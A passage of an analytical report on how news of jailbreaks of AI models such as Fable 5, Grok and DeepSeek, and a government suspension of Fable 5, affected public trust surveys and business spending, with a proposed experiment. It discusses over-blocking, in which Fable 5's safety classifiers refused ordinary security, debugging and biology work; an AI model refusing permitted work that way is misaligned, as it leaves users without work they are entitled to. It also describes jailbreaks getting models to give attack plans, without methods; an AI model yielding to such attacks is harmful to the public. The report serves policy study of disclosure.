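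That account is still OpenAI's summary of somebody else's work. Readers have some reason to believe it because it is unfavourable to OpenAI and because AISI could contradict it. The public has less evidence when government testers say nothing. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The outlet is a weak source for such a claim, but the report fits the administration's other conduct. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

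If CAISI stays silent, people will learn its opinion of a company's safeguards mainly from the company. That has already happened once, when Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI could have published a short statement giving the hours of testing and the number and severity of the jailbreaks found. Attackers would have learned very little from it, and readers could have used it to check Anthropic's summary.

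Keeping a jailbreak's method secret therefore does more good than harm while the jailbreak works, and sometimes afterwards. But withholding whether a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took mostly protects the developer's reputation. Some jailbreaks are exceptions, such as those so simple that even a general description would reveal the method, but an independent tester could judge these case by case.

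Fear of the government's response has led to another kind of secrecy. Pliny the Liberator, who had posted his claims about Fable 5 within days of its release, reportedly said later that summer that he had a universal jailbreak but would not publish it because he feared governments would ban models. Withholding the prompts kept them from criminals, but unless he told the developer about the technique, the developer could not block it before somebody else found it, and nobody could check his claim.

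## What surveys and spending show about trust, 2023 to 2026

Officials who act on a jailbreak usually leave a record, such as an order, letter or agreement, but customers and the general public rarely do, so researchers have to survey them or look at what they buy. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2023, but mostly about jobs, privacy or the technology in general, and less often about the companies that develop it.

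### What the pollsters asked

An academic survey of 1,099 US adults, conducted between May and July 2023, gives an early baseline for trust in AI companies. Average trust was a little below the midpoint of 4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025).

One question in that survey came close to the subject of jailbreaks. It asked whether people trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions, with "no" counting as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The paper reports an average of 4.84, but this looks like a copying error, because a question about government power has exactly the same average and spread. The paper also gives a combined score of 3.34 for trust in the industry, which is the average of three questions. The other two averaged 3.42 and 3.19, so the third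 should be

3 × 3.34 − 3.42 − 3.19 = 3.41

On that figure, people leaned slightly towards doubting that developers could control their products, well before most people could have heard of a universal jailbreak.

The AI developer Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest survey, in which the polling firm YouGov questioned nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Anthropic published the results on 12 June 2026, the same day the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5, so the answers predate that order. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses daily surveys by the research firm Morning Consult on whether people trust particular brands. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results of a yearly series with Bentley University, and YouGov (2026) ran its own poll in spring 2026.

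| Source | When and whom | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | May–July 2023, 1,099 US adults | Trust in AI companies, from 1 to 7 | Average 3.42 |
| Anthropic | 1 Nov–11 Dec 2025, 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over | Trust in AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099 US citizens | Trust in AI to provide accurate information | 47% "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |
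| Laughlin | March–April 2026, 700 to 5,000 people a month per brand | Trust in a brand to "do the right thing" | OpenAI: 32% trust, 23% distrust. Anthropic: 17% trust, 9% distrust |
| Laughlin | 6 May 2026, 1,048 US adults | Trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly | 14 points more distrust than trust |
| Gallup | 2026, US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |

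The results differ so much partly because the questions differ. Someone who believes everything in a company's system card could still not want that company to decide how AI is developed, and so would not be among Anthropic's 15%. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot. Only the brand figures concern named developers, and no question in the table mentions safeguards or jailbreaks.

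Low trust in AI companies should also be compared with trust in other institutions. In Anthropic's survey, only 20% trusted the federal government with decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts. In Laughlin's survey, the federal government's score for using AI responsibly was twice as bad as AI companies' score. The 43% figure suggests that many people would trust an outside tester more than a developer, although respondents were probably thinking of professors rather than pseudonymous hackers.

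Many Americans have no view of particular AI companies. In March and April 2026, the share with no opinion was 44% for OpenAI, 73% for Anthropic and 80% for xAI, the maker of Grok. A jailbreak can hardly destroy trust in a company among people who have no opinion of it. Laughlin's main measure is net trust, the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, which is hard to interpret when so many people have no opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar net trust, at 9 and 8 points, but about twice as many people had an opinion of OpenAI, and those with an opinion of Anthropic were somewhat more favourable.

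Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America. Jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the gap, because experts had jailbroken both companies' models and both companies had said so. Politics is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of one point in 2024. Anthropic's partisan gap was still one point, even after its public quarrel with the Trump administration.

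### Whom people blame, and what they fear

When YouGov asked who should be legally responsible if an AI system produces defamatory content, 25% said only the user who prompted it, 49% said both the user and the company, and 18% said only the company. For content that encourages self-harm, 74% held the company at least partly responsible. The question did not say whether the user had to get past any safeguards, but the answers suggest that the public would find "a user tricked our model" a weak excuse.

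People do worry about the harms that safeguards are meant to prevent. In the same poll, 44% were very concerned about AI being used to create harmful weapons, and 39% about it making crime easier. More were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio (63%) and the erosion of privacy (54%).

Such fears may affect support for regulation more than distrust of developers does. Bullock and colleagues found that people who saw AI as riskier were much more likely to support slowing its development. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support this, but the link was less than a third as strong. These are correlations, so they cannot show that changing someone's view of AI's risks or of AI companies would change their policy views. If they do reflect cause and effect, news of a jailbreak would increase support for regulation mainly by making AI seem dangerous, and less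 by making a company seem unreliable.

### What happened to trust as jailbreaks spread

Public trust mostly rose as published jailbreaks became common, which suggests that they did not have a large effect on it. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI improved gradually for two years, reaching 31% in 2025, before falling to 27%. Over the same two years of improvement, jailbreaks went from a hobby of early ChatGPT users to a regular subject of news reports.

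Morning Consult's monthly figures show that average net trust in ten AI brands rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 in October. The first jailbreaks of GPT-5 and Cisco's and CAISI's reports on DeepSeek came out during that period. This news did not stop trust from rising, though trust might have risen faster without it.

Net trust then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin points to a wave of bad news in late 2025 about layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. He does not mention jailbreaks, and his explanation rests only on timing. People kept using chatbots as their trust fell, and the share of Americans who said they used them rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

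International figures are harder to reconcile with jailbreaks having a large effect on trust. ChatGPT is broadly the same product everywhere, with the same published weaknesses. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in it rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives the change, by as much as 11 points in Indonesia. It fell in the other three, by 1.4 points in the United States, 3.1 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia. Trust rose by 4.6 points in Britain, where a government institute publishes some of the best-known jailbreak results. This weakens the argument that trust fell in those three countries because most reports of jailbreaks are in English.

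### xAI's fall and Gemini's rise

Among the ten brands, xAI's net trust in the United States fell the most in the year to April 2026, by 5.5 points. Google's Gemini was the only one with a large gain, about 6 points. The difference-in-differences method that Bachmann and colleagues used on German carmakers would give

−5.5 − (+6.0) = −11.5 points

as the effect of whatever happened to xAI and not to Gemini. It would be easy to attribute this to weak safeguards, since Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in xAI's model in October 2025. But he reported it privately, so the public could not have reacted to it then. Gemini's safeguards were not impenetrable either. In spring 2026, GAO's investigators got attack plans from both Gemini and Grok, and GAO published nothing about this until the autumn.

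The estimate also depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison.

| xAI compared with | Change in the comparison | Estimated effect on xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.0 | −11.5 |
| Average of the other nine brands | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| Perplexity | −5.4 | −0.1 |

None of these comparisons is obviously right, and xAI and Gemini were especially unlikely to have moved in parallel. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was closely associated with the Trump administration, and Democrats' average trust in AI brands fell steeply between October 2025 and April 2026 while Republicans' hardly changed. Google could put Gemini in front of people who already used its other products. Gemini also gained 31 points in Vietnam and 29 in Brazil, so something largely unrelated to American news about AI safeguards was helping it.

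DeepSeek is a better test, because CAISI's damaging comparison of its safeguards with those of American models came out in September 2025, in the middle of the year in question. DeepSeek's net trust fell by 1.5 points over the year, and the other nine brands fell by an average of 1.4:

−1.5 − (−1.4) = −0.1 points

The measurement is too rough to rule out an effect of a few points, although none is visible. If Morning Consult's samples behave like simple random ones, chance could move DeepSeek's score by about two points in either direction with 5,000 respondents a month, and by about six with 700. The Cisco report also came out before the measured year began in April 2025, so some of the damage may already have been done by then. Even at the end of that year, 68% of Americans had no opinion of DeepSeek.

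### Experiments on watching an AI fail

An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers decide who sees a failure. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested a widely used trust questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then rated the systems. Seven of the questionnaire's statements express trust and five express distrust. Its designers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but the ratings fitted much better as two separate scales.

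This matters for jailbreaks because a person can hold both attitudes at once. A programmer may trust a model to write good code but distrust it because strangers can use it to attack computers. A single score, such as Morning Consult's net trust, could stay the same while both attitudes became stronger.

Neither Scharowski and colleagues nor any of the pollsters tested how people react to news of a jailbreak, and results about ordinary failures may not carry over. A wrong answer lets down the user, whereas a jailbroken chatbot does what its user wants after the developer had said it would refuse. The questionnaire's results would probably depend on whose position participants imagined themselves in. Some might even conclude that the model was more capable than they had realised, as may have happened with Fable 5. Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* says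 the government's order fuelled the belief that Anthropic had built something unlike any earlier AI system.

The nearest evidence comes from other products. In the voting-machine experiment, people's confidence in the count fell by well under one point out of ten. The televised crash tests that Pruitt and Hoffer studied had no measurable effect on sales. These results suggest one news story about a jailbreak would have a small effect, but voters and car buyers were judging products they had known for years.

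### What businesses bought after the suspension

Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company, publishes monthly figures on which AI companies its customers pay. According to Benaich (2026) in *AI adoption in 2026*, Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it made any payment for an AI product that month. The figures measure behaviour rather than opinion, but they cover only Ramp's customers, and a firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as one that spends millions.

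In May, the month before the suspension, 41% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). Anthropic's share rose to 42.4% in June, as Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports, and to 43.5% in July. The June figure might not reflect customers who left in protest, because many would already have paid for the month, but the July figure should. OpenAI, the obvious alternative, gained only 0.2 points over the two months.

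Anthropic's share grew more slowly after May. It rose by 2.5 points in May, 1.4 in June, 1.1 in July and, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 0.3 in August. The suspension may have contributed, since the largest drop in growth came in June, but growth was lowest in August, when Fable had been back for a month. OpenAI's share barely grew in those months, so Anthropic was not losing new customers to its main rival. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share had reached 44.8% by October.

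Revenue figures also show no exodus of customers. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, a 38% increase over the two months that included the suspension. Nobody knows what the increase would have been without the suspension.

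However, this was an easy test of customers' loyalty. The order affected two models, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester's advice to its clients, points out that most large companies had not yet built Fable into anything important because it had been available so briefly. Customers might have reacted very differently to a suspension of Opus 4.8, which many businesses relied on.

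### Losing access

After the suspension, advice to business customers was mostly about how to keep working if a model became unavailable. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* (2026) called dependence on a single model "a fatal liability" and told companies to pay for backups. It warned that reverting to an earlier model from the same developer would seldom be enough. Gartner also expected public criticism of companies that kept using a vendor the government had targeted, even if those companies never lost access.

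Forrester recommended systems that can switch between developers, with replacement models tested in advance. It advised against simply moving to a European or Chinese developer, which would exchange one government's control for another's. It added that because the government had cited a jailbreak as its reason, and jailbreaks are always possible, any model might become unavailable if somebody found one.

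A jailbreak can thus worry customers who have no fear of what the model will say, because a government might respond by switching the model off for everyone. This risk is new, since software flaws in the 1990s rarely led to such a shutdown. It also gives customers a reason to want flaws kept quiet, or at least reported to the developer and not to officials, while customers worried about dangerous answers should want the opposite.

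In their recommendations, neither firm tells customers to compare how well models resist jailbreaks or mentions a procurement rule that sets a minimum. A buyer would need a standard test for either, and there was not yet an agreed scale even for the severity of a single jailbreak. The governments that kept DeepSeek off official devices in 2025 did not use jailbreak results as a criterion either.

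Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that President Macron suggested at the G7 summit that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared that Washington might cut off their access. He had an interest in saying so, since France has its own AI companies.

By August, American businesses did not seem to have acted much on this fear. Ramp tracks how many use model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models through one service and make switching easier. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share using these platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about 0.26 points a month. It then rose to 6.4% in August, or 0.3 points a month, which is hardly faster. In June, 93% of the businesses on these platforms also paid Anthropic. Large companies may need more than two months to redesign their systems, and a company can also prepare by signing a second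 contract directly with OpenAI or Google.

### Unsafe answers, over-blocking and price

Businesses were slow to take up Fable 5 after it returned. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in its first month back, Fable accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Tokens are the fragments of text that developers use to set charges for their models. The businesses in this sample were somewhat more technical than Ramp's usual customers, so Fable's real share was probably lower.

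In a breakdown of July spending that Willison quotes, the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% and Fable for 8%. These businesses were still buying from Anthropic, so a loss of trust in the developer after the jailbreak and the suspension cannot explain why they preferred one of its models to another.

Fear of unsafe answers is also a poor explanation. Fable had stronger safeguards than Opus 4.8, so a company worried mainly about harmful output had no reason to choose Opus. The growth of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is further evidence against it. In spring 2026, xAI was the fifth most distrusted of more than 3,000 brands among Americans who had heard of it. Yet the share of Ramp's businesses that paid it rose from 4% in July to 6.3% in October, a much larger gain than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Kharazian credits its coding product and a popular agent. However, companies' software engineers may never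 have shared the public's distrust.

Some customers have a direct reason to care about jailbreaks. A company that puts a chatbot on its website exposes it to attacks from strangers and will be blamed for what the chatbot says. Customer-service departments' share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, so this group was growing quickly. Kharazian expects such departments to choose cheap, fast models over the most capable ones. If he is right, the customers most exposed to embarrassing jailbreaks are not paying extra for the best-guarded products.

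Two explanations remain for Fable's slow start, and both predict that a customer would stay with Opus 4.8. Early users complained within hours of the June release that Fable's safeguards were so sensitive that the model was close to unusable, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic's new classifier then increased the over-blocking. Fable was also expensive. It took 6% of the tokens but 11.4% of the money, which means that a Fable token cost

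(11.4 / 6) ÷ (88.6 / 94) ≈ 2.0

times as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models.

Ramp blames the price, and so does the *Financial Times* report that Gizmodo summarises. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol supports this explanation. Sol's stricter safeguards also affected some harmless users, but it cost about half as much as Fable and made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. If over-blocking alone were the cause, it should have hurt both models. The comparison is not conclusive, because Sol may have blocked fewer ordinary coding requests than Fable, and neither company has published figures that would settle this.

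Spending data broken down by both department and model could separate the two explanations. Fable's classifiers mostly interfere with security, debugging and biology work, while everyone pays the same price. If over-blocking were the main problem, marketing and legal departments should have adopted Fable much more readily than engineers. Ramp began recording spending by department in the autumn but has not broken those figures down by model.

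Over-blocking is the only complaint that stronger safeguards make worse. A developer that responds to a published jailbreak by blocking more requests may reassure officials but lose customers, and those lost customers would look the same in the spending data as a loss of trust.

### A study that could isolate the effect

People who read about jailbreaks follow AI more closely than people who don't, and probably had stronger opinions to begin with. To measure how the news affects trust, researchers would therefore have to choose at random who sees it.

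Researchers could recruit 6,400 adults and give each of them one of four short, true articles about the same developer. One would describe a universal jailbreak of its model, without the method, and another a minor jailbreak. A third would be about customers losing access to a model for two weeks. The comparison group would read about a new product feature. Each group would have 1,600 people, because detecting a change of five percentage points in a share near 50%, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about

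16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600

people per group.

The participants would fill in separate scales for trust and distrust a week before reading, straight afterwards and four weeks later. They would also say how far they believed a specific claim, for instance that the model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, and rate a rival developer, to detect spillover. At the end, to measure behaviour as well as opinion, each would choose between a free subscription to the developer's chatbot and one to the rival's.

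Comparing the two jailbreak articles would show whether readers care how serious a jailbreak is. Bayes' rule implies that they should care a great deal. If both articles lowered trust equally, developers would be right to complain that headlines about minor jailbreaks mislead people. The article about lost access would show how much of the reaction to an episode like Fable's was unrelated to safeguards.

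Researchers would still learn little from such an experiment about businesses, which buy through committees and contracts. To study them, the clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could wait until a developer had fixed a jailbreak and agreed to its publication, then randomly choose one of the next ten weeks to publish it. Researchers would track how much firms already using the model spent on it from four weeks before publication to eight weeks after, and compare this with spending on models whose jailbreaks had been fixed but not yet published. Because the dates were random, they would coincide with price cuts and rival launches only by chance.

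A single disclosure would prove very little, so the study might need dozens. The study could also underestimate the damage if one company's jailbreak made customers wary of all AI companies, because spending on the comparison models would fall too. Tracking the same customers' spending on other software would help reveal a decline in spending across AI companies.

The delay between the fix and the news would help explain changes in spending. When Fable 5 returned, customers learned of the fix and encountered the stricter classifier on the same day, so nobody can tell which they were reacting to. If several weeks separated the two, a fall in spending after the fix would point to over-blocking, and a further fall after publication would point to a loss of trust.
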